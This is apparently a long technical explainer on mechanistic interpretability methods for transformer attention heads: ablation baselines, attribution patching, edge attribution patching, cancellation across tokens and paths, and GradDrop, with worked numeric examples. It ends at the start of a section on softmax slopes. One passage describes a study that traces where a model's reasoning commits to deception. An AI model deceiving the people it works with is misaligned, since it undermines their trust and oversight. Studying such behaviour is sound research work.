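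Li and Janson object that a patched value may insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing, as well as delete what the head conveyed about the input. In their example, a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without that information, a reasonable prediction would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With the component's value from the other input, the model assigns the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. This result is useful evidence for tracing how the model tells the inputs apart, but it greatly overstates the effect of losing the component's information.

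A variant called resample ablation draws the other prompt at random and averages over many draws. The first-order estimate is linear in the baseline, so the average signed estimate over random baselines equals the estimate for mean ablation. Any difference between the true average effects must come from curvature. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied heads that map a token such as "Monday" to the next in its sequence, and found similar total effects on this behaviour with the two methods, 27% with mean ablation and 30% with resampling.

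### The constant that does least damage

Li and Janson propose a baseline that minimises spoofing. Optimal ablation replaces the output with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; c),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x;c)$ is the model's prediction with the component fixed at $c$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original prediction $M(x)$. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and each of them is at best as good as $a^*$.

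The comparison of the methods covered the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In the patched version of each prompt, random other names replaced the original names.

| Replacement | Average damage (KL divergence) | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of this, median component | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
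| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Patched (names changed) | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with a better constant than zero avoids about nine-tenths of the damage that zeroing causes. Li and Janson attribute all such excess damage to spoofing. They concede that an optimal constant can instead understate the damage, by activating mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task.

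Optimal ablation works poorly with gradient scores. The first-order estimate is linear in the baseline, so it has no minimum and cannot be used to find $a^*$. Li and Janson start from the mean and run gradient descent on the constant, which takes many more passes through the model. Their loss, the KL divergence from the original prediction, also cannot be used for a first-order score. It is zero at the normal output and never negative, so its gradient there is zero, and every head would score zero with every baseline. A researcher who already has $a^*$ can put it into the displacement formula, but needs a different metric, such as the logit difference.

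With second derivatives, an approximate answer is available in closed form. For a single unit with output $a_s$, gradient $g_s$ and second derivative $h_s$ on example $s$, Asiaee derives

$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s (h_s a_s - g_s)}{\sum_s h_s},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. When the gradients are zero, this is an average of the outputs weighted by curvature. If the second derivative is 3 where the unit outputs 4 and 1 where it outputs 6, the best constant is $(12 + 6)/4 = 4.5$, closer to the value for the input on which errors cost more. With equal curvature it is the ordinary mean, 5.

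### Longer displacements and larger errors

The baseline also affects how accurate the linear estimate is, since the leading error term grows with the square of the displacement $\delta$. Suppose the metric in the 4-or-6 example has a second derivative of 0.1 around each output. The error is then $0.05\,\delta^2$, which averages 1.3 for the zero baseline (52% of the score), 0.05 for the mean (10%) and 0.2 for the swap (20%).

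The mean has an advantage here that holds in general. For any constant baseline $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|b - a\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|a - \mu\|^2 + \|b - \mu\|^2,$$

so the mean gives the smallest average squared displacement. Zero adds the squared length of the mean output, which is large for a head that mainly writes a constant. An output from an independent random prompt gives twice the mean's squared displacement. A closely matched prompt can give much less, because most of the head's output stays the same.

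However, the length of the displacement is only a rough guide to the error. The estimate is exact over any distance if the metric is linear along the displacement, but it can be inaccurate even over a short distance if the metric curves sharply.

### Matching the baseline to the question

The baseline should be the value that the head's output will have in the intervention being estimated. That value is zero if the head will simply be deleted, its mean output if the engineer will fold that mean into a bias, and its output on the other prompt if the goal is to find heads that respond to a difference between two prompts. Optimal ablation is suited to measuring how well the model could do without a head's information, but this requires real ablations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup heads, matches the baseline to the intervention when it compares several gradient methods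 with zero ablation. It adapts two of these methods, which were designed for patching, to use a zero baseline.

Choosing a circuit with one kind of replacement and evaluating it with another can reduce accuracy. The MIB benchmark evaluates circuits by patching everything outside them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports MIB results for Llama 3.1 in which the same gradient method is applied to the connections between components with two baselines, patched values and means. The benchmark measures the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so 0 is the best score. Circuits chosen with patched values had an average gap of 0.08, compared with 0.15 for those chosen with means, and did better on all five tasks.

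First-order estimates can be close to real patching results for the most important heads when both methods use the same replacement. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B, using mean values in both. The Pearson correlation was 0.983, and 19 of the top 20 heads were the same. The Spearman correlation was only 0.60, so the order of the many less important heads was much less reliable. The study did not use the patching scores to predict the effect of later zeroing groups of heads on clean prompts, because both the replacement and the starting prompt were different.

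Someone who overlooks such a difference may wrongly blame the linear approximation for the error. If a researcher scores the 4-or-6 head with a gate and checks it with mean ablation, the estimate is 2.5 and the measured effect is 0.5, even though the metric is linear. In a linear model, the gap between each head's signed estimate and its signed measured effect is exactly $\sum_i \mu_i \cdot g_i$. A researcher can compute this term from the stored gradients to see whether it explains the disagreement.

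Another test is to move the output only a tenth of the way to the baseline and scale the estimate down to match. If the error comes from simple curvature, the relative error falls to about a tenth of its value for the full step, but if the baselines differ, it does not disappear as the step shrinks.

Two ablations with the same name can also cover different positions. Li and Janson leave the first position untouched when they zero a head, because that position holds the same padding token in every prompt. A gate that covers all positions includes the first one.

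Bugs in the code can cause more serious errors. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a correct zero ablation with one applied after the output projection, the same misplacement as in Lu and colleagues' gates. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057 and no top-five heads in common. Saha Roy found that the code for the gradient estimate had cut the gradient's path through later attention layers. Restoring the path raised the estimate's correlation with exact mean ablation from 0.36 to 0.84, with the baseline unchanged.

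## Attribution patching with pairs of prompts

Researchers call the first-order estimate attribution patching when the head's replacement output comes from another prompt. Nanda developed the method at the AI company Anthropic in early 2022 to quickly find activations worth actually patching. Zhang and Wang describe it as a standard tool in automated searches for circuits.

### The procedure

Nanda illustrates the method with a pair of IOI prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so it calls for "John". On both prompts, the metric $M$ is the logit difference in favour of "Mary". These steps estimate the effect of putting each head's corrupted output into the clean run:

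1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Store every head's output at every position, and keep the intermediate values that backpropagation needs.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the same outputs. This run needs no gradients.
3. Compute $M$ from the clean run's logits and run one backward pass. Store the gradient of $M$ at every head's output.
4. For each head, subtract the clean output from the corrupted one, multiply each difference by its gradient and add up the products.

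As with the gate gradient, the score is the same whether the code stores the vector a head adds to the residual stream or the head's attention-weighted average of the values, $z$. With $z'$ for the corrupted run, the score of head $h$ is

$$\hat\Delta_h = \sum_i \sum_d \left(z'_{h,i,d} - z_{h,i,d}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_{h,i,d}},$$

where $i$ runs over positions and $d$ over the numbers in the head's output. In GPT-2 small, each head has 64 such numbers per position. For a 15-token prompt, the clean outputs, the corrupted outputs and the gradients therefore take up 138,240 numbers each, about half a megabyte. Training code normally keeps only the gradients of the weights, so the researcher has to ask for the activation gradients explicitly.

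Here is the calculation for an invented head with two numbers per position, on a prompt of three tokens:

| Position | Clean output | Corrupted output | Difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0.3, 0.1) | −0.2 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−4, 2) | (0.5, 0.2) | −1.6 |

The head's score is −1.8, so patching it at all three positions should lower the logit difference by about 1.8, mostly through the last position. The first position contributes nothing despite its large gradient, because the prompts have not yet diverged there.

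Adding the scores of all the heads in a layer gives the estimate for patching the layer's whole attention output. Scores from different layers can't be added this way because some effects would be counted twice. For example, the gradient at a head in layer 7 already includes effects that pass through the heads of layer 8.

Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes per prompt pair, even when real patching would need billions of passes, as it would for the 2.7 billion neuron activations that Kramár and colleagues count for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Trying a second metric on the same pair takes only another backward pass.

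The subtraction requires the two prompts to line up token by token. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which looks for where a model's reasoning commits to deception, compares a deceptive sentence with an honest continuation. If the honest text is shorter, the paper extends it with further sentences until there are enough tokens, then matches the tokens by position. It sums the scores over the whole deceptive sentence. Since the matched tokens can be different words, the differences also reflect wording.

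Prompts of equal length can still be poorly matched. Nanda suspects that a model recognises the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum at different tokens within their names. If so, patching one position would introduce the new landmark, while patching another would only disrupt recognition of the old one.

### Patching into the clean or the corrupted run

The steps above put corrupted values into the clean run, which Kramár and colleagues call noising. Nanda's original version uses denoising, which puts one clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how far this restores the clean answer. The gradient always comes from the run that receives the patch. In the example, denoising reverses the signs of the differences and needs new gradients. If the new gradients are (0.2, 0.1) at position 2 and (0.4, 0.1) at position 3, the score is 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.5, not 1.8.

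Noising tests whether the model needs a head's clean output to keep its answer, and denoising tests whether that output is enough to restore it. Suppose two heads output $u$ and $v$, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the metric is $uv$, the model needs both heads. Noising the first head lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but denoising it changes nothing because $v$ is still 0. If the metric is $u + v - uv$, an OR gate like the one described earlier, noising the first head has no effect, but denoising it raises the metric from 0 to 1.

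The first-order estimate is exact in all four cases because each formula is linear in $u$ when $v$ is fixed. The zeros therefore come from patching one head at a time, not from the linear approximation.

Denoising is also harder to interpret when the model confidently prefers a different answer on the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, a patch that only removes the preference for "John" brings it to 0. This counts as recovering half the effect, even though the patch creates no preference for "Mary".

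The direction of patching can also affect how well the estimates work. On IOI, Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of attribution patching did notably worse with denoising than with noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

### Logit difference, log probability and probability

The logit difference between two answers equals the difference between their log probabilities, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total. The logit difference is also linear in the logits, so the final softmax adds no error to the estimate. Nanda recommends this metric when a task has two competing answers.

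The log probability of the right answer curves like the logistic loss in the earlier example, so attribution patching can greatly understate the damage from noising when the model is confident. It tends to overstate the recovery from denoising, because on a corrupted prompt where the right answer's probability $p$ is only 0.01, the curve starts steep and flattens as $p$ rises.

Kramár and colleagues nevertheless used the negative log probability. The logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, and that choice may mean little when a sentence has several plausible endings. When they tried three metrics on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in the language model Pythia-12B, their results did not seem sensitive to which metric they used.

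A large effect on log probability can look small when measured in probability. Raising an answer's log probability from −10 to −5 may be half the way to the clean value, but it raises the probability only from 0.00005 to 0.007. For first-order scores on a single prompt, using probability changes only the scale, because the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. Every head's score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Averaging over prompts can change the ranking, because prompts on which the receiving run gives the answer a higher probability get more weight.

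### Why it works for heads and fails for the residual stream

Nanda compared attribution patching with real patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. The estimates matched well for the outputs of individual heads, whole attention layers and every MLP except the first, and for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention weights. They were poor for the first MLP and the residual stream.

This evidence comes from one task in a small model. Kramár and colleagues later found that the estimate missed many queries and keys in larger models, especially where attention was saturated, and they developed a correction.

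The first MLP in GPT-2 small seems to work largely as an extension of the token embeddings. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and there is no reason to expect the model to treat a point halfway between the embeddings of "John" and "Mary" as halfway in meaning. A linear approximation between the two is therefore poor.

A backup head's attention changes partway through the replacement, but the effects largely cancel over the full step. The linear estimate can make such a head look important when exact patching shows little effect, and the sign may be wrong. Nanda considers this useful in a search because it can reveal a redundant head that exact patching would miss.

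The residual stream is a harder case because replacing it changes everything that later layers read. Before each layer and before the final logits, the model also normalises the stream, dividing the vector by a measure of its size. In simplified form, the normalisation is $N(r) = r/|r|$, and its first-order approximation is

$$N(r + \delta) \approx \frac{r + \delta_\perp}{|r|},$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the displacement perpendicular to $r$. The part parallel to $r$ drops out, because lengthening or shortening a vector does not change its direction.

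Suppose the final residual stream is (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the metric is the first component of the normalised stream minus the second. Replacing the entire stream lowers the metric from 1 to −1, a true effect of −2. The linear approximation keeps only the (0, 1) part of the displacement (−1, 1), so it adds the new direction without removing the old one and predicts a normalised stream of (1, 1). The metric there is 0, so the estimated effect is −1, half the true effect.

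This error appears even though no attention or MLP layer follows. Nanda had expected the estimate to be nearly perfect for the residual stream close to the output, and was surprised that normalisation made it inaccurate.

A head usually makes a much smaller change. If the stream is (10, 0) and patching a head adds (0, 1), the true effect on the same metric is −0.104 and the estimate is −0.100. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the change from a head is also likely to be almost perpendicular to the rest of the stream.

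Nanda suggests treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. This gives exactly the right answer in the whole-stream example. But if patching a head moves the stream from (10, 0) to (11, 0), the normalised vector does not change, while the constant divisor predicts a rise of 0.1 in its first number. Kramár and colleagues similarly conclude from a geometric analysis that a constant divisor helps when the two streams have similar lengths but point in very different directions, and mostly hurts when they are close together. A constant divisor is therefore a poor choice for scoring heads.

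### From heads to the connections between them

A head's score does not show which later components use its output. A researcher can find out by patching a single connection, or edge, so that the later component receives the corrupted version of the earlier head's output while everything else receives the clean version. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The later head can use the earlier one's output in its queries, keys or values, so there are 28,512 edges between heads alone.

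Nanda showed how to estimate all of these from the same three passes. The input to head $v$'s queries is the residual stream, a sum to which the earlier head $u$ contributes $a_u$. Changing $a_u$ on this edge has the same effect as adding the change to the input, so the score is

$$\hat\Delta_{u \to v} = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v},$$

where $x_v$ is the input to $v$'s queries, treated as a separate copy of the stream. Every edge into that input shares one gradient, and a matrix multiplication gives the scores for all pairs.

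In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) turned attribution patching into a method for finding circuits, called edge attribution patching. They took the absolute value of each edge's score, averaged it over prompt pairs and kept the edges with the highest scores. ACDC, the earlier algorithm they compared against, tests each edge by actually patching it in a separate forward pass.

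The comparison covered three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than (completing dates) and Docstring (documenting Python functions). Earlier researchers had worked out a circuit for each task by hand, and Syed and colleagues measured how well each method separated the edges in that circuit from the rest. Edge attribution patching did best on IOI and Greater-Than. ACDC did better on Docstring when it used the KL divergence as its metric. Edge attribution patching cannot use the KL divergence because the gradient of that metric is zero at the clean run.

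The estimates were not very accurate. On Docstring, where the model was small enough to patch every edge, the measured effects correlated only weakly with the estimates ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were typically about half as large. The worst estimates were for edges from the token or position embeddings, where the metric levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value.

Even when the estimated effects are far off in size, the method can still select the important edges if their scores are distinct enough from the rest. On IOI, the scores of edges in the known circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, against 0.008 for the others. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark circuits, which were found by hand, are imperfect, so an edge counted as a mistake may actually matter. On Docstring, running ACDC on the edges the gradient method kept worked better than the gradient method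 alone.

### Recent work on heads

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* used attribution patching to find the heads that contribute to a pattern-completion task (such as continuing AAABAAA with B) in models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Its corrupted prompts scramble the patterns but keep the vocabulary and layout. For each corrupted prompt, it estimates the effect of inserting a head's average output over all clean prompts, rather than its output on a single paired prompt, at the final position only. The metric is the probability of the right answer. Across 17 models, zeroing heads in order of their scores reduced accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than zeroing random heads. Zeroing heads chosen for their resemblance to human brain activity reduced accuracy by at most 12.8 points more than zeroing random ones.

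In models that process images as well as text, the corrupted input can be an altered image. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to find which heads drive internal features for spatial relations such as "above". The researchers replaced the embeddings of all image tokens with an average over 256 examples and left the question unchanged. Each feature is a direction in the residual stream, so their metric was the stream's inner product with that direction, summed over the text after the image. They did not use the feature's activation as the metric because it passes through a threshold that can block the gradient.

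Batra and colleagues scored heads in both directions, once with gradients from the original run and once with gradients from the altered run. The two directions shared two of their top three heads for "in front of", two for "at the back of" and only one for "above". The highest-scoring heads attended to relevant parts of the image and the lowest-scoring ones did not. This difference makes the ranking more plausible, but attention maps cannot confirm the size of a head's effect.

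*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) checked the method against real patching in two models that control robots, measuring effects by layer instead of by head. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and measured effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946. In the other model, π0.5, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. For changes to directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

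## Cancellation across tokens, examples and paths

A first-order score adds up positive and negative contributions from different token positions, examples and paths through the later layers. If these contributions nearly cancel, a head with large effects gets a small score. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the researcher wants to measure, and the fix depends on where the cancellation happens.

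### Token positions

The gate gradient for a single example, $\sum_i a_i \cdot g_i$, sums the signed contributions from each position. If a head contributes +0.3 at one position and −0.3 at another, its gate gradient is 0. This is correct for pruning, because deleting the head removes both contributions and, to first order, leaves the loss unchanged. Adding the absolute values would give 0.6, which does not estimate the effect of deleting the head. Michel et al. and Molchanov et al. both combine the positions before taking the absolute value.

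Someone tracing how a model works may instead want to know where in the prompt a component matters, and summing scores over positions hides this. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the sum hides on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. It used edge attribution patching to rank the edges, or connections between components, in two ways. One ranking added the absolute scores of all positions, and the other added the signed scores within each example before taking the absolute value. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. For the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

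Adding absolute values also has a drawback, because an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues ranked edges by their largest absolute score at any position instead of their summed absolute scores, 17.5% of the top 1% changed. They therefore score each position separately. On the Greater-Than task, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had far fewer edges. Avoiding cancellation may not explain all of this gain, since their method also adds edges that run between positions.

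Separate scores for each token position are easy to average when every prompt has the same structure. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues group the tokens into labelled spans, such as the subject of the sentence, and add the signed scores within each span, so positive and negative scores in the same span can still cancel.

Cancellation was milder in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which scored edges in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Adding the signed scores over positions preserved 87–93% of the total absolute score. The position where the model makes its prediction contributed 64–74% of that total, which left relatively little at other positions to cancel it.

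### Examples

Averaging over examples can also make a head look unimportant. Here are two invented heads, each scored on two examples:

| Head | Gate gradients | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40, −0.38 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.152 |
| B | +0.05, +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The signed mean ranks B first, while the mean absolute value and the mean square rank A first. To first order, removing A lowers the loss by 0.40 on one example and raises it by 0.38 on the other. The average loss hardly changes, but the model behaves quite differently on both examples. For this reason, Michel and colleagues call the absolute value crucial.

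To measure this kind of cancellation, Kramár and colleagues define a cancellation ratio,

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x \Delta(x)\right|}{\sum_x |\Delta(x)|},$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the measured effect of patching on prompt pair $x$. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. With the estimates in the table in place of measured effects, it is 0.97 for head A and 0 for head B. Kramár and colleagues found that effects frequently cancel across IOI prompts, though they did not test how many components a signed average would cause them to miss.

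They define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but estimate it with the average absolute value, which is never smaller. Even with perfect estimates on every example, head A would score 0.39 when its contribution by this definition is 0.01. This is reasonable for a filter, because real patching will show which scores are too high.

The mean absolute value and the mean square can also rank heads differently, even when no effects cancel. Suppose one head responds to only one name, with an effect of 1 on one of 120 prompt pairs and no effect on the others, while a second head has an effect of 0.05 on every pair. The first head has a mean absolute value of about 0.008, so it ranks well below the second head, at 0.05. Its mean square is also about 0.008, which ranks it above the second head, at 0.0025. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that responded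 only to a particular name. Whether such a component should rank highly depends on the purpose of the score.

### Why the signed average vanishes at a minimum

Cancellation over examples is most extreme when training has reached a minimum of the loss. A head's output is proportional to its output matrix $W_O$, so raising its gate by 1% has the same effect as multiplying $W_O$ by 1.01. If the average gate gradient over the training set were nonzero, scaling $W_O$ slightly up or down would lower the training loss. This is impossible at a minimum, so the average must be zero for every head, however important the head is.

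A head can have an average gradient of zero and still affect the loss. For example, if the average loss is $L_0 + 2(\xi - 1)^2$, the slope at $\xi = 1$ is 0, but removing the head ($\xi = 0$) raises the loss by 2. This increase comes entirely from the curvature, which is why some pruning methods drop the gradient term and use only second-order terms.

The argument holds only for the loss the model was trained on, averaged over its training data. The average can be far from zero on other data, or with a metric such as the logit difference. If training also penalises large weights, by adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, the average gate gradient at the minimum of the penalised loss is $-\lambda \|W_O\|^2$. Ranking heads by the signed average would then amount to ranking them by the size of their output matrices.

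Real networks rarely reach an exact minimum. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) reports that zero gradients are uncommon in image networks, and that adding the first-order term to second-order pruning scores improved the results significantly. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), a method for pruning language models, first assumes that the term is zero but later adds first-order corrections. The signed average may therefore contain some information, but not the part that training has removed.

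### Sensitivity and expected change

When the gate gradients average to zero, their mean absolute value depends only on how widely they vary between examples. Molchanov and colleagues make this precise for the quantity $y$, the product of an activation and its gradient. If $y$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}|y| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma.$$

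The absolute-value score therefore measures how strongly the loss on a typical example reacts to the head's gate. It does not estimate how much the average loss would change if the head were removed. Choi and colleagues introduce the score as the expected first-order increase in loss, but this is accurate only if removing the head would raise the loss on every example. Their proof instead uses the score as part of an upper bound, which is valid because a signed change can never exceed its absolute value.

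Sensitivity could still be the better guide for pruning, since a head that strongly affects individual examples may become more important once other heads are gone. An experiment by Molchanov and colleagues gives this idea some support. They measured how removing each feature map alone changed a bird classifier's loss, then pruned the maps in two orders without retraining or measuring again. One order started with the maps whose removal lowered the loss most, and the other with those whose removal changed it least in either direction. The second order gave higher training accuracy. They attribute this to large changes making the network unstable as they accumulate, even if each one lowers the loss on its own.

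This result supports avoiding large changes in loss of either sign, but it does not directly test the absolute value in the head score. Molchanov and colleagues took the absolute value of the change in loss over the whole dataset, whereas the head score uses the absolute value for each example. Head A would be nearly irrelevant by their measure, because its effects on different examples cancel before the absolute value is taken.

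### Helpful and harmful heads

Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. Both gate gradients of head B are positive, so removing it should lower the loss on both examples. A head with gradients of −0.05 on both gets the same absolute score, although removing it should raise the loss.

Some trained models contain harmful heads. In the translation encoder of Michel and colleagues, removing any one of the four harmful heads raised BLEU by 0.15 to 0.24 points from 36.05. An absolute-value score could protect such heads from pruning because a more harmful head gets a higher score.

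The sign of a score also helps identify what a head does. Syed and colleagues grouped their edge scores by the known role of the head at the start of each edge. Most scores were negative for name mover heads and positive for negative name movers, which lower the logit difference on IOI. Scores for heads that act earlier in the circuit, such as those that detect a repeated name, were centred around zero, so the sign was most informative for heads that directly affect the output logits.

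In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) sort heads into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant ones. They freeze the model's weights and train all the gates together to predict the right text, rather than taking a gradient at 1. They train once with a small pressure towards 1 and once with a small pressure towards 0. A facilitating head's gate stays near 1 both times, an interfering head's gate stays near 0, and an irrelevant head's gate follows the pressure. In Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, switching off interfering heads raised the probability of the right text, and switching off facilitating heads lowered it. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same three categories to correct errors that a model makes with high confidence. An unsigned score would not be enough for this, because it does not show which heads to suppress.

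However, a head's role can depend on which other heads are active. Nam and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds. On a set of syntax tasks, between 51% and 59% of heads, depending on the model, counted as interfering in at least one run, but at most 0.2% did so in all ten. On mathematics, at most 1.3% did so in all ten. A gate gradient is always measured in the complete model, so it doesn't have this random variation between runs. But its sign may be wrong after an engineer removes several other heads.

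A signed mean is the right choice for predicting the average change in a metric, or for comparing with an average over real ablations. It works best when a positive value means the same thing on every example, as with the logit difference in favour of the right answer. It also needs enough data. If further examples split evenly between +0.40 and −0.38, it would take about 1,500 to bring the standard error of head A's mean down to 0.01, the size of the mean itself. A researcher who stores each example's gate gradient can calculate both the signed and the absolute mean, and a large gap between them reveals cancellation.

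### Direct and indirect effects

Even on a single example, a head's effects along different paths to the output can cancel. The head's output stays in the residual stream to the end, where it contributes to the logits. Its direct effect is the change in the metric when the head's output changes but the outputs of all later layers are held at their original values. Its indirect effect comes from later layers, which receive the altered stream as input and produce different outputs. The two add up to the total effect measured by patching.

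When self-repair gives them opposite signs, the total effect can be a small difference between two large numbers, which makes it hard to estimate.

Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the linear approximation gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, it gives −0.9975. The estimated total is

$$1.00 - 0.9975 = 0.0025,$$

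only a twentieth of the true value. An underestimate of 5% would instead give 0.0975, almost twice the true value, and an overestimate of 10% would give −0.045, with the wrong sign. An error that would hardly matter for either path alone can therefore make the head almost disappear from the ranking.

Taking the absolute value of each example's score cannot fix this cancellation. The backward pass adds the gradients of all paths before it reaches the head, so this example's score is already 0.0025 when the researcher takes its absolute value.

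Ranking heads by their direct effects is an alternative that is easy to compute for all components at once, but it misses every head that matters only through later layers. For example, a head's outputs at earlier positions have no direct effect on the prediction at the final position, because only attention can move information between positions.

### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues address cancellation between paths with GradDrop, part of AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer $\ell$, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This removes every path through layer $\ell$, as if the layer's output were fixed at its clean value, but the gradient can still flow past the layer along the residual stream.

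Let $g_i^{(\ell)}$ be the resulting gradient at a head's output at position $i$. The estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped is

$$\hat\Delta_h^{(\ell)} = \sum_i (a'_i - a_i) \cdot g_i^{(\ell)},$$

and the final score combines the absolute values of these estimates over all $L$ layers:

$$\hat c_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat\Delta_h^{(\ell)}(x)\right|\right].$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the head's own layer blocks all of its paths, so that estimate is always zero.

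In the example above, assume that the model has 12 layers and that the entire indirect effect passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect, 1.00. Dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.0025 as before. The score is

$$\frac{1.00 + 10 \times 0.0025}{11} \approx 0.093,$$

about 37 times the ordinary estimate. This is not an accurate measurement of the true effect, 0.05, but it moves the head up the list, where real patching can check it.

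GradDrop changes the scores of most other heads much less. If only 3 of the 12 layers carry a head's indirect effects, at least 8 of the 11 possible nonzero estimates equal the ordinary one, so the score cannot fall below 8/11 of its usual size. Kramár and colleagues argue that the score is unlikely to rise more than about threefold without a lot of cancellation.

However, the method cannot distinguish a small total effect from none. If the indirect effect in the example were −1.00, the true total would be 0, but GradDrop would still give 1/11, or 0.091. Such a head is a false positive if the goal is to predict the result of patching, but it may still interest a researcher looking for heads whose removal the model can compensate for. The score also has no sign, because it takes absolute values over layers.

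This requires $L$ extra backward passes per prompt pair. For the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, that is about as much compute as 64 forward passes, compared with four for ordinary attribution patching. Dropping a layer changes only the gradients that have passed back through it, so each backward pass can reuse earlier results and start at the dropped layer. This reduces the extra compute to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ full backward passes, or 16.5 for Llama 3 8B.

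### Evidence for GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts about cities and their countries, one about Barcelona and the other about Beijing. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives among the MLP neurons. To check whether cancellation had caused these errors, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the three most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect.

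A ratio of 5.35 means that an indirect effect at least 4.35 times the size of the total effect opposed the direct effect. The ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 are therefore good evidence of cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths. GradDrop can help in that case too, because dropping a layer may remove one of those paths and leave another.

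These three cases are neurons, and the evidence for attention heads is weaker. On the same prompts, most of the improvement for attention components came from a separate correction for saturated attention weights, and not from GradDrop. (Terms can also cancel inside the derivative of the softmax, which GradDrop does not address.)

GradDrop also helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because near-exact cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. Suppose the example head has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.70 on a second pair. With the same 5% overestimate, the estimate is 0.265 and the true total is 0.30. Averaged over both pairs, the absolute estimate is 0.134 and the true effect is 0.175, so the head is no longer a false negative, even though taking absolute values does not correct the estimate on the first pair.

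Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs. For a collection of prompts they leave it out, and for attention components they keep only the saturation correction. They also omit GradDrop when scoring individual connections. Paths that cancel in a head's total score can appear there as separate edges with opposite signs, so GradDrop adds less information but still requires a lot of computation.

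## Saturated attention and changes to the backward pass

When attention is saturated, the softmax is nearly flat. Kramár and colleagues keep a correction for this case that replaces part of the gradient with an exact calculation. Later methods instead change the rules of the backward pass, which has led to a disagreement over whether a score should estimate the effect of changing one component or several together.

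### The slope of a softmax

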